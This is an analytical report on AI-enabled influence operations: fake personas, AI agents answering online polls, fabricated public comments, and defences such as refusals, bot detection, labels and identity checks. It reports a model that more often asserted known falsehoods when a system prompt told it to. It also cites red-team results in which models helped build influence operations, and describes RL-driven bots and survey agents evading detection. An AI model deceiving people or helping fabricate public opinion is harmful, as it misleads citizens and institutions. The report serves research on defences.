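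Attribution is also getting harder. Investigators used to judge whether a state was likely to be behind an operation by how sophisticated it was. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which is mainly about hacking, warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign, because people can use models to do things they lack the skills to do themselves.

### The dispute about impact

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI at Oxford, and Sacha Altay argue that limited demand, scarce attention and existing loyalties keep the effects of AI propaganda small. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experiments on persuasion but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting people's attention and changing views they already hold are difficult. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language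 model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. AI would then save a campaign between a quarter and a half of the cost, which is useful but much less than one might expect from a technology that makes writing nearly free.

Reply networks avoid part of the cost of getting attention by replying to posts that people are already reading. But readers only glance at these replies, while the large effects in experiments came from whole conversations. A glance may be enough to suggest that many people support a candidate, but it is unlikely to change the mind of someone who has opposed that candidate for years.

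In their 2025 paper on AI swarms, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expected persistent, coordinated personas to be harder to detect than older botnets. In their October 2026 paper, Schroeder and colleagues write that there is still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. The agent campaigns that the New York Times reported from Iran, China and Israel come closest, but they were crude. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, in which people supply judgment, local knowledge and access while models produce content in volume and keep the personas consistent. The Social Research Center fits that description fairly well.

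The two camps largely agree about what investigators have found so far but disagree about what it means for undetected operations. Simon's argument implies that these also have little effect, because they face the same shortage of attention. If Schroeder and colleagues are right, the known cases are a poor guide to the rest, because they don't include the best-disguised personas. The weakness of their position is that no number of failed searches could refute it, so a failed search shouldn't count in its favour either.

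The Clemson network offers some evidence for both sides. It drew very little response from real people, as Simon would expect. But Linvill and Warren found no sign in archived data that X had suspended any of the network's accounts in eight months, even though the accounts never replied to anyone and often posted about the same few politicians. More convincing personas could presumably last longer.

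Schroeder and colleagues discuss African countries, where an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025. This connected minority includes many of the journalists, officials and politicians who set the national agenda, and their posts feed radio programmes that reach everyone else. An operator who wants to influence them doesn't need mass attention. Linvill makes a similar point about politicians who misread the online conversation. Neither has yet measured whether politicians change their positions as a result.

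Interviews offer some support for the idea that influence operations mainly aim to change what public opinion appears to be. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. In Taiwan, fact-checkers, researchers and officials saw deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how common certain views looked online. In India, many influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage. The interviews show how people in the field understood these campaigns but can't establish how well the campaigns worked.

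### What platforms would have to release

Only the platforms have the records that could settle most of these questions. Access to X is more expensive and complicated for researchers than it was when the site was called Twitter. Warren told Jackson that the team studying Storm-1516 read the full text of only a sample of posts and mostly worked with counts from commercial monitoring tools, such as the number of posts that mentioned both Zelenskyy and a yacht.

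X recently took down a network of 200,000 accounts. That figure is not enough to determine how many people read the accounts' posts, or whether those readers already agreed with them. To measure exposure, researchers would need the posts of every network a platform removes and a record of which users saw them and when, in a form that protects those users' identities.

Estimating how many personas escape detection would require different data. A platform could draw a random sample of its active accounts and investigate each one thoroughly, using login and payment records that outsiders never see. If its ordinary methods had flagged only a tenth of the personas found in the sample, the position of Schroeder and colleagues would look much stronger. Simon's position would look much stronger if the investigation found hardly any personas that those methods had missed.

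Effects on opinion are the hardest to measure because they are probably small. If a network shifts the people who see it by half a point on a 100-point scale, and answers have a standard deviation of 30, an experiment would need about 56,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Academic surveys are seldom that large, so a study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. A platform could reach those numbers by removing a network's posts from the feeds of randomly chosen users a week before removing them from everyone else's, then surveying both groups. A valid objection is that some users would see the fake posts for a week longer than necessary, although users often see such posts for months already. The survey would also need to ask people how much of the public they think supports each side and how warmly they feel towards the other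 party, because a network could change either without changing anyone's own position.

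## Fabricated opinion in polls and public consultations

Researchers who measure a campaign's effect with a survey assume that the respondents are real people. Institutions also count opinions through polls and public consultations, in which an agency invites comments before it makes a rule. A synthetic persona that gets counted doesn't need to persuade anyone or have an audience, so the shortage of attention that limits propaganda on social media matters much less here.

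### Synthetic respondents in opinion polls

Many online polls draw on panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small payments. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to take such surveys. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, with a new demographic persona for each survey and a memory of its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions survey firms use to catch bots and inattentive people. A typical survey cost about five cents to complete. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without entering them on a survey website, so the pass rate measures the quality of the answers, not how easily an agent can get into a real panel.

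A short instruction to favour one party changed the agent's answers but not the party its persona claimed to support. The agent chose the Republican candidate for 2028 in 97% of runs when told to help the Republicans, and the Democratic candidate in 99% when told to help the Democrats.

Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each. Adding between 10 and 52 such responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. For example, if 1,600 people split 808 to 792, the trailing candidate would take the lead with 17 extra responses. Lopsided results are much harder to change. A poll of 1,600 people that found 67% for a carbon tax and 33% against would need 544 fake responses against the tax to show a tie, about a quarter of the enlarged sample.

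The panel decides whom to invite to a poll, which makes it harder for an operator to get even 17 responses in. If a pollster draws 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, an operator needs roughly 1,000 accounts on that panel to expect 17 invitations. Westwood acknowledges this obstacle and thinks polls that recruit by post or by dialling random numbers are probably immune.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that Westwood showed an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link, but wrote as if it could also stay in a panel for months with a credible history and no suspicious patterns across its accounts. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of its five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a large survey platform, but the distinction they draw is sound. Their complaint that Westwood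 withheld the code is only partly fair, because Westwood published the code that generates the answers and withheld the scripts that submit them.

Agents can also distort research without any political instruction. Westwood repeated an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy, using an agent in place of human participants. The agent guessed the hypothesis in about 85% of runs. Its support for a strike differed by 34 points between the two cases, while the difference among people in an earlier study was about 9 points. Persuasion experiments that recruit participants online are open to the same kind of error.

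### How many respondents are artificial

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey with 12 detection tests to AI agents, to 211 people in person and to respondents on seven platforms. They kept the five tests that commercial agents often failed but people rarely failed, and flagged anyone who failed at least one.

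| Respondents | Flagged as possible AI |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

A flag doesn't prove that an agent answered, because people at home can look things up or paste text. The samples were also small, at 76 to 205 respondents per platform. Prolific's rate was not reliably different from the rate among people tested in person.

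The true rates could be higher if better agents escaped detection, but Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely. The only agent that was never caught had a designer who knew all the tests, and it cost $6.23 per survey when the survey paid $1. That would deter someone cheating for money, but not someone who wants to change a poll, since 52 responses would cost about $324 and the main expense would be the panel accounts.

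A Prolific-funded preprint from April 2026 found much less contamination. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the preprint flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests older scripted bots. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so less selective recruitment might yield worse data. Both studies found the most problems on Mechanical Turk, and neither supports the idea that agents have already overrun the better platforms.

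Agents run to earn survey payments would still shift political results slightly. With no partisan instruction, Westwood's agent chose the Democratic candidate for 2028 by 56% to 38%. If such agents made up a tenth of a sample and the human respondents were evenly split, the poll would show the Democrat about two points ahead.

Much of the bad data comes from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how researchers traced apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little or no English and wanted the money. They also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker identification numbers.

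Real respondents also use language models as writing aids. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34% of Prolific respondents said they had used AI on open-ended questions. Respondents have less reason to use AI on tick-box questions, which most polls rely on.

### Polls with no respondents

In August 2026, a poll with no respondents fooled a mayor's campaign. Median Strategies, a previously unknown firm, had posted invented results for three races. They gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead over David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass a lead of about 12 points over councilmember Nithya Raman. The third poll covered the Nevada governor's race.

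*What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that Bass cited the Los Angeles poll as evidence of "gaining momentum", the California Post covered it, and social media accounts that collect polls shared the results. The New York Times and the poll tracker FiftyPlusOne asked the firm for basic information, got no reply and left the polls out. The firm admitted the fabrication on 17 August, after inquiries from the Los Angeles Times, and called it a "short-term social experiment". Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old graduate, then told The Guardian that he had done it alone, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*.

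The measurable effects were small. On the betting market Kalshi, the price of a Bass victory rose from about 63 to 65 cents after the mayor's post, in very light trading. In Wisconsin, Crowley won by half a point. The Washington Examiner's *Fake polling firm says it published misleading report* (2026) says the fake poll contributed to a false belief that Hong would win. However, Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes that belief as a broader consensus, and Peoples and colleagues found little reaction to the Wisconsin post.

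Asking how the firm did its work was enough to stop this fake. Mary Radcliffe of FiftyPlusOne admitted that it might have been accepted if the answers had been plausible, and a language model could help a more patient forger write such answers. Pollsters can also alter the results of real interviews. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that another pollster moved some respondents in a Florida survey to a candidate they hadn't chosen, because the results didn't fit its view of the race.

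### Whose name is on the letter

Public consultations are easier to enter than survey panels because anyone can usually write in. The letters can involve quite different kinds of help or deceit.

| Kind of letter | Does the named person exist? | Does that person hold the view? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented person | No | Nobody does |
| Real name used without consent | Yes | Unknown |
| Real supporter using a writing aid | Yes | Yes |

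Only the last of these is legitimate participation, though it can still distort a count. Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a citizen register an objection to housing projects and then sends it to every project under review, so one real person's opinion appears many times.

The best-known fraud in a public consultation predates capable language models. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. About 8.5 million of these came from a pro-repeal campaign funded by the broadband industry, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A college student who wanted to keep the rules submitted about 7.7 million more under invented names.

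Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether machine-written letters to legislators would pass as genuine. In a field experiment published in 2023, they sent 7,132 American state legislators letters on six issues, some written by people and others by GPT-3. Legislators answered the GPT-3 letters only about two percentage points less often. A reply shows that an office considered the letter worth answering, not that the letter changed a vote. However, GPT-3 is far weaker than current models.

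### Gas heaters in California

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while such matters usually draw a handful. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company.

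Agency staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about the letters sent in their names. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who hadn't written could be from about 15% to 95%. The check therefore shows that some letters were probably unauthorised but gives almost no indication of how many.

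At least some of the letters may be genuine. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had approached more than half a million people, so a 4% response would produce 20,000 letters, and some senders might have forgotten clicking on a form. Other details look more suspicious, such as an email that thanked the agency's own director for opposing a rule the agency had written. The chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign, and nobody has shown that it did. Letters sent in people's names without their consent would be fraudulent whether a person or AI wrote them.

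It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink, who was promoting the campaign, claimed they made "a massive difference". But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so any of these pressures could have decided it.

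Regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area were considering a similar rule on gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company sent at least 85 of the letters urging caution, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for them. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had sent nothing. In spring 2026, agency staff recommended a one-year delay. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 that quarter, but Takemura dates the letters to 2025, so the donation is weak evidence that Chevron paid for them.

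In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents named as senders knew nothing about them. Anyone who writes under a real person's name runs this risk. Inventing a person avoids it, but that person won't appear on a voter roll.

### Reasons and numbers

Fabricated comments perhaps shouldn't matter much, because a consultation isn't a vote. Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that US agencies have to address the substance of comments but aren't legally required to consider how many they receive. Twenty thousand copies of the same argument count as one, and the Environmental Protection Agency often posts a single letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

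Mass campaigns are also old. Comments published on the main federal website averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Most of that growth came before language models could have caused it.

The argument works best for federal agencies dealing with template letters. Model-written letters can make the same point in thousands of different ways, which makes them harder to group, and staff who have to read them all may miss the few that contain something new. A letter can also include false evidence, such as an invented landlord's account of what a heat pump cost to install, and an agency that weighs reasons will take that account into consideration. The argument is weaker for local boards because they include elected politicians, who have a strong incentive to count letters.

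Journalists sometimes report comment totals that anyone could have inflated without a language model. Until September 2026, the federal website Regulations.gov let a commenter claim to represent up to 999,999 people and added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and raised the count from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a rule about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000.

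### From a wrong count to a wrong picture

A false count of public opinion could make later genuine comments more one-sided. For example, regulators might delay a heat-pump rule after receiving thousands of fabricated objections. If news reports then attributed the delay to local opposition, residents who favour the rule might conclude that their neighbours don't, and fewer of them would comment in the next consultation.

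The evidence for this loop is uneven. The California cases support the first step, though the effect of the letters can't be separated from that of other pressures. In the case of the grants rule, reporters passed on an inflated count. No one has measured whether residents of either region changed their view of their neighbours, and the experiments that corrected people's estimates of climate opinion suggest that such a change would have at most a small effect on their behaviour.

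Good polls are the usual way to break such a loop. Researchers had to compare people's guesses with survey results to learn that Americans underestimate support for a carbon tax. A regulator who doubts the letters it receives can likewise poll a random sample of residents, ideally recruited by post. That costs more than using an online panel, and the difference will matter more if online panels become less trustworthy.

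## Tests of refusals, detection, labels and identity checks

A pollster who writes to randomly chosen residents keeps most synthetic personas out, because the pollster decides whom to ask. A forum that anyone can join depends instead on AI companies to stop their models from writing the personas, platforms to find the personas' accounts, laws that require labels, or checks that each account belongs to a person.

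### What providers forbid and how often models comply

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid deceptive political personas. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits using its models to create fake endorsements, voter letters, comments or other "astroturfed" activity (faked grassroots support). It also bans mass messages that a campaign sends under its own name, though a campaign may use ChatGPT to help draft a speech that a person will deliver.

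Anthropic bans deceptive political campaigns and fake content meant to influence political debate. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports how often two Claude models responded appropriately.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 single requests about elections, half harmful and half legitimate | 99.8% | 100% |
| Simulated conversations that build up an influence operation step by step | 90% | 94% |

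The second test is more relevant to synthetic personas because it covers fake identities and lets the simulated operator try several approaches. A 6% failure rate is low for one conversation, but if each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic might ban the account first. Deployed models also have extra monitoring and instructions. However, Anthropic designed and ran the tests itself, and it gives no separate figure for requests to play a deceptive political persona.

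Results for later models are mixed. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor on a new set of election conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that Mythos 5.1 mishandled single harmful requests of all kinds somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also more often followed system prompts that told it to assert things it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the company's enforcement of its rules but gives no refusal rates, so nobody can compare the two companies on this point.

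Anthropic also tests whether a model can plan and run an influence campaign by itself. The models it tested in April refused nearly every task when their training and safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards later scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. That caution is reasonable because simulated people are poor at reproducing real changes of opinion.

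### Fiction, divided work and open weights

A request for one persona rarely reveals its purpose. A novelist, a debate coach, a survey researcher and someone running fake accounts could all ask a model to write as a retired oil-field mechanic who opposes the carbon tax, and get much the same text. Refusing would fail the three legitimate users and do little to stop the fourth, who could write a single character by hand.

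Better evidence of deception comes from the context of a request, such as hundreds of similar biographies or a connection to software that posts automatically. OpenAI's rules therefore focus on scale and distribution. Providers also investigate patterns of use afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes eight months of these investigations, during which the company shared intelligence with authorities and other companies when it thought this appropriate.

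One company's tool may do what another's refuses to do. Ahmed describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, in which the video and image company Runway left the ballots out of a picture of ballot tampering and Google's Gemini put them back on request. The same researchers found that six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure, while every tool they tested produced convincing fake media. But a model that reliably rejects falsehoods may still write opinions for an invented voter, and opinions made up most of what the 686 pro-Trump accounts found by the Clemson researchers posted.

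A model can also refuse to help with a campaign without stopping it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The person also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, which OpenAI judged to be part of a large and sustained effort.

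Anyone who has the parameters of an open-weight model can train away the refusals its developer trained in, and no provider monitors its use. An operator who switches to such a model may not lose much persuasive power. In the British experiments on conversations, a small open model with help in choosing its replies persuaded people about as well as a version of GPT-4o.

### Looking at texts and accounts

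If a model does write the persona, someone can still try to detect it from the text. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, performs well in independent tests. But Pangram needs at least 70 tokens and works best on more than 100 words, and many forum comments are much shorter. AI wording also doesn't prove that a persona is fake, since a real resident may have used a model to polish the wording of their own opinion.

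An account offers more to examine, such as its age, how often it posts and whom it follows. These signals can mislead because some genuine users behave like bots, as Ferrara notes in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2023).

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, compared how well people and software detect bots that adapt. On an imitation social network, 80 bots ran four campaigns over five days, including one in favour of a wealth tax. A learning program controlled each campaign's bots. It was rewarded when they gained followers or shifted other users' sentiment, and penalised when an automatic detector suspended them. The researchers recruited 225 Americans, of whom 86 took an active part, and asked them every day which accounts they suspected of being bots.

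Participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots. Of the accounts that one participant reported, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those that two participants reported. Participants got no better at spotting bots over the five days, during which nobody told them whether they had been right.

| Method | Share of accused accounts that were bots (precision) | Share of bots caught (recall) |
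|---|---|---|
| People's reports, with more weight for better reporters | 67% | 51% |
| Most precise detector with no training on this network | 56% | 60% |
| Several detectors combined, after training on this network | 83% | 68% |
| The same combination plus people's reports | 87% | 68% |

Most of the improvement came from training the detectors on accounts from the same network, which a platform can do only after someone has correctly identified some of a campaign's bots. Adding people's reports raised precision by four points and left recall unchanged. Even this gain may be overstated, because the reports were weighted by each person's accuracy in the same experiment. La Gatta and colleagues also recommend a voting method that is said to have done better overall. Its reported F1 score is 0.80, but F1 is an average of precision and recall, which are both given as about 0.74, so at least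 one of these figures must be wrong.

### Why a good detector accuses so many people

One of the untrained detectors classified every account as a bot and had a precision of 51%, so about half the accounts in that comparison must have been bots. Bots presumably make up a much smaller share of most real communities.

The best method had a precision of 87% and a recall of 68%. If half the accounts were bots, it wrongly flagged about 10% of the people. On a platform with 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them bots, it would catch about 675 bots and wrongly flag about 9,900 people, so only 6% of the flagged accounts would be bots. The last column of this table shows a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people.

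| Share of accounts that are bots | Chance that an accused account is a bot, best tested method | The same, hypothetical detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 99% |
| 5% | 26% | 83% |
| 1% | 6% | 49% |

Each detector's error rates stay the same from one row to the next, but there are more people to flag wrongly and fewer bots to find. A platform can still use such a detector to choose accounts for a closer look. With 1% bots, a second check as accurate as the hypothetical detector would raise the share of flagged accounts that are bots from 49% to about 99%, provided that the two checks made their mistakes independently. Two checks that both rely on posting frequency would tend to wrongly flag the same frequent posters.

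The same arithmetic applies to the "AI shields" that Schroeder and colleagues propose, which are optional filters that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. If 1% of accounts belonged to a swarm, about half the accounts labelled by even the hypothetical detector would belong to real people. Schroeder and colleagues also note that swarms could send in false reports to get their opponents labelled.

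### Whom the public suspects

Ordinary users make similar mistakes. Botometer, a public service run by Indiana University, gave Twitter accounts a score from 0 (human-like) to 1 (bot-like). In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) studied Botometer's records from September 2020 to June 2023, excluding bulk queries by researchers and scripts. Of the 834,749 accounts users checked, 16.5% scored 0.8 or higher and 31.5% scored 0.2 or lower.

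The accounts people checked with Botometer were about twice as old as typical accounts, had more followers and were more likely to post about politics or cryptocurrency. People seldom checked fans of Korean pop music, even though those fans post a lot and often repeat themselves. Elmas thinks people may suspect accounts more for what they advocate than for how automated they look, but also notes that Botometer's users, who mostly speak English, may rarely have come across these fans.

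Suspicion was a better guide when several people shared it. At least five users checked each of 801 accounts on the same day, and 28% of those accounts scored as bot-like. The platform had suspended 22% of the 801 by August 2026, compared with an estimated 13% of checked accounts in general. Still, most of the 801 were neither suspended nor clearly bot-like, and the one checked by the largest group of users belonged to Elon Musk. Botometer's scores are also only estimates, and the records end before language models were common on social media. The records are therefore better evidence of human suspicion than of how well people would recognise a modern persona.

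### Looking at groups

Some of the users who sent Botometer feedback mentioned accounts that seemed to act together, which a score for one account can't capture. Coordination can be a strong clue. Suppose two strangers each share one of 1,000 equally popular articles every day. The chance that they share the same article as each other on three given days in a row is about one in a billion. A platform with a million accounts has roughly 500 billion pairs, so about 500 pairs would still match by chance, but matches on five days in a row would almost never be accidental.

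But real people don't choose articles at random. Members of the same party or church share the same links within hours, and a genuine protest can look highly coordinated. Schroeder and colleagues regard telling genuine coordination from artificial coordination as a central difficulty, and a swarm's varied posts would make it harder. They want platforms to monitor coordination continuously, let outsiders audit the results and test the detectors against simulated swarms. Researchers know which accounts belong to a simulated swarm, so they can count the accounts a detector wrongly flags, which they usually can't do with real campaigns.

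Looking for coordination has an advantage over judging content, because a platform can decide whether 40 accounts that oppose a carbon tax have one operator without deciding whether the tax is a good idea.

### Whether labels help

Labels would leave some of the job of judging what is authentic to readers. Elmas summarises an experiment in which Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found that labelling content as AI-generated made it seem less authentic but made nearby unlabelled content seem more authentic. If only honest users obeyed a labelling law, it could therefore make unlabelled personas more believable.

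A speaker that seems less authentic can still be persuasive. In Lin's election experiments and the Russian experiment on moral dilemmas, speakers openly identified as AI influenced people. Neither study gave the same arguments to people who thought they came from a human, so disclosure may have reduced the effect.

Labels might work better against a fake majority than against a persuasive argument. An argument for a carbon tax is just as good when a model writes it, but ten comments labelled as AI are no evidence of what ten neighbours think. The Russian experiment offers some support for this, since its participants seemed to feel little social pressure from an openly artificial voice.

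American campaigns almost never label AI-generated content voluntarily. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Their detectors marked 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated. The researchers searched the websites and found one disclosure. They also inspected 505 X posts with apparently AI-generated images and found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform.

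The image figures are less reliable than the text result. The team tested its image detector on 340 pictures, half of them AI-generated, and it misclassified roughly a third of the AI pictures and a tenth of the others. If it had wrongly flagged campaign pictures at the same rate, it would have flagged about 10% of them even if none were AI-generated. It flagged 6.1%, so its false-positive rate there must have been lower, but nobody knows how much of the 6.1% is error. Some of the 505 posts may therefore have had nothing to disclose. A constant error rate would not easily explain the rise in detected content from 2024 to 2025 in several kinds of race.

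About half of US states ban deceptive AI content in elections or require a label on it. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared candidates before and after these laws took effect and found no overall difference in how much AI content they used. Candidates for federal office used slightly less when a law was in effect, but the researchers don't claim that the laws caused this. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and many apply only in the last one to four months before an election. A campaign that uses a model to write an ordinary policy page breaks none of them, so the result is weak evidence about whether a broader law would work.

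### Laws on undisclosed bots

California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote in an election. Operators who clearly disclose the bot aren't liable under the law. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, automated, so it's unclear whether it covers an account that a person supervises. It also may not cover a persona that objects to a rule on gas heaters in an agency's consultation, because the consultation isn't an election.

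The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception makes sense for a newspaper, but an operator of synthetic personas could also use it as an excuse not to label posts after only glancing at them.

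Newer rules mostly concern images and recordings. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to label the images their models generate with information about their origin and to offer free detection tools. Ahmed reports that chatbots still failed to recognise AI-generated images when the Brennan Center tested them after the law took effect. OpenAI now adds an invisible watermark and a signed record of origin to its images. Neither measure helps readers tell whether a commenter who claims to be a mechanic is a real person.

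A covert operator who already breaks a platform's rules is unlikely to start labelling posts because a law requires it. Labelling laws probably have more effect on domestic consultancies and advocacy firms, which are easier to find and have clients and money to lose if they are taken to court.

### One account per person

An identity check tries to limit how many accounts an operator can have, whoever or whatever writes the posts. It doesn't have to reveal anyone's name to the forum. One design works like this:

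1. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks that someone is a real person who has no credential yet. It then signs a digital credential, which the person keeps on their phone along with a secret number.
2. When the person joins a forum, the phone combines the secret number with the forum's name to calculate a code. The same person always gets the same code on that forum and a different one everywhere else.
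3. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the code comes from a valid credential but not from which one.
4. The forum accepts one account per code.

The forum learns that its 3,000 members hold 3,000 different credentials, but not who they are. Two forums can't compare their codes to find shared members. An operator who wants 1,000 personas now needs 1,000 credentials.

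The identity check doesn't show that the credential's owner writes the posts. A member could rent the account to somebody else or let a model run it. If people rented theirs out for $20 a month, 1,000 personas would cost $20,000 a month. That would stop a hobbyist and inconvenience a small consultancy, but a government could easily pay it. Criminals would also have more reason to steal accounts, because a verified one is worth more.

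Schroeder and colleagues raise most of the other objections themselves. Millions of people online have no identity documents, so a strict rule would exclude them along with the bots. Using fingerprints or eye scans instead creates new privacy risks, and no one can replace a stolen iris pattern. Rules that require real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Anonymous credentials reduce that danger but don't eliminate it, because the issuer still knows who applied and can refuse them. A government that issues credentials could also create extra ones for its own operators, and governments are among the main suspects in known influence operations.

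Schroeder and colleagues still consider stronger proof of origin one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, repeating the verification periodically to catch stolen accounts, and perhaps charging a symbolic fee. They report no trial of these measures. The case for them is probably strongest where responses are counted, as in a public consultation, and weakest in a support group whose members would leave rather than show an identity document.

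### An observatory and access to data

Outsiders can't tell how well these defences work on real platforms. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international institutions. Its members would agree on standards of evidence, combine technical signals with journalism and whistleblower reports, and publish verified accounts of incidents. The observatory would not impose penalties, but regulators could use its accounts to decide on them. Researchers would analyse platform data in controlled settings that protect users' privacy.

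Common standards would be useful because AI companies, platforms and universities now describe influence operations in ways that are hard to compare. An independent body could also publish failures, such as a church group wrongly suspected of being a swarm. Companies have little reason to disclose these failures, but without them nobody can estimate how often a detector makes false accusations.

Setting up an observatory matters less than getting it the right data. If it received only what companies volunteered, its findings would have the same bias as the companies' own reports. It would need viewing records and random samples of accounts, which only platforms can supply. Platforms have reasons to withhold both, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers, and an accurate count might embarrass them.

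Schroeder and colleagues therefore favour legal requirements, backed by the threat of exclusion from app stores and advertising markets. They acknowledge that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes, and that politicians who benefit from manipulation may not want to pass the law. A narrower requirement would be easier to defend. It could require a platform that removes a network to give approved researchers the posts and anonymised viewing records within a fixed time. This would not require anyone to rule on what is true or give anyone new power to remove content, although the platform would still decide which networks to look for.
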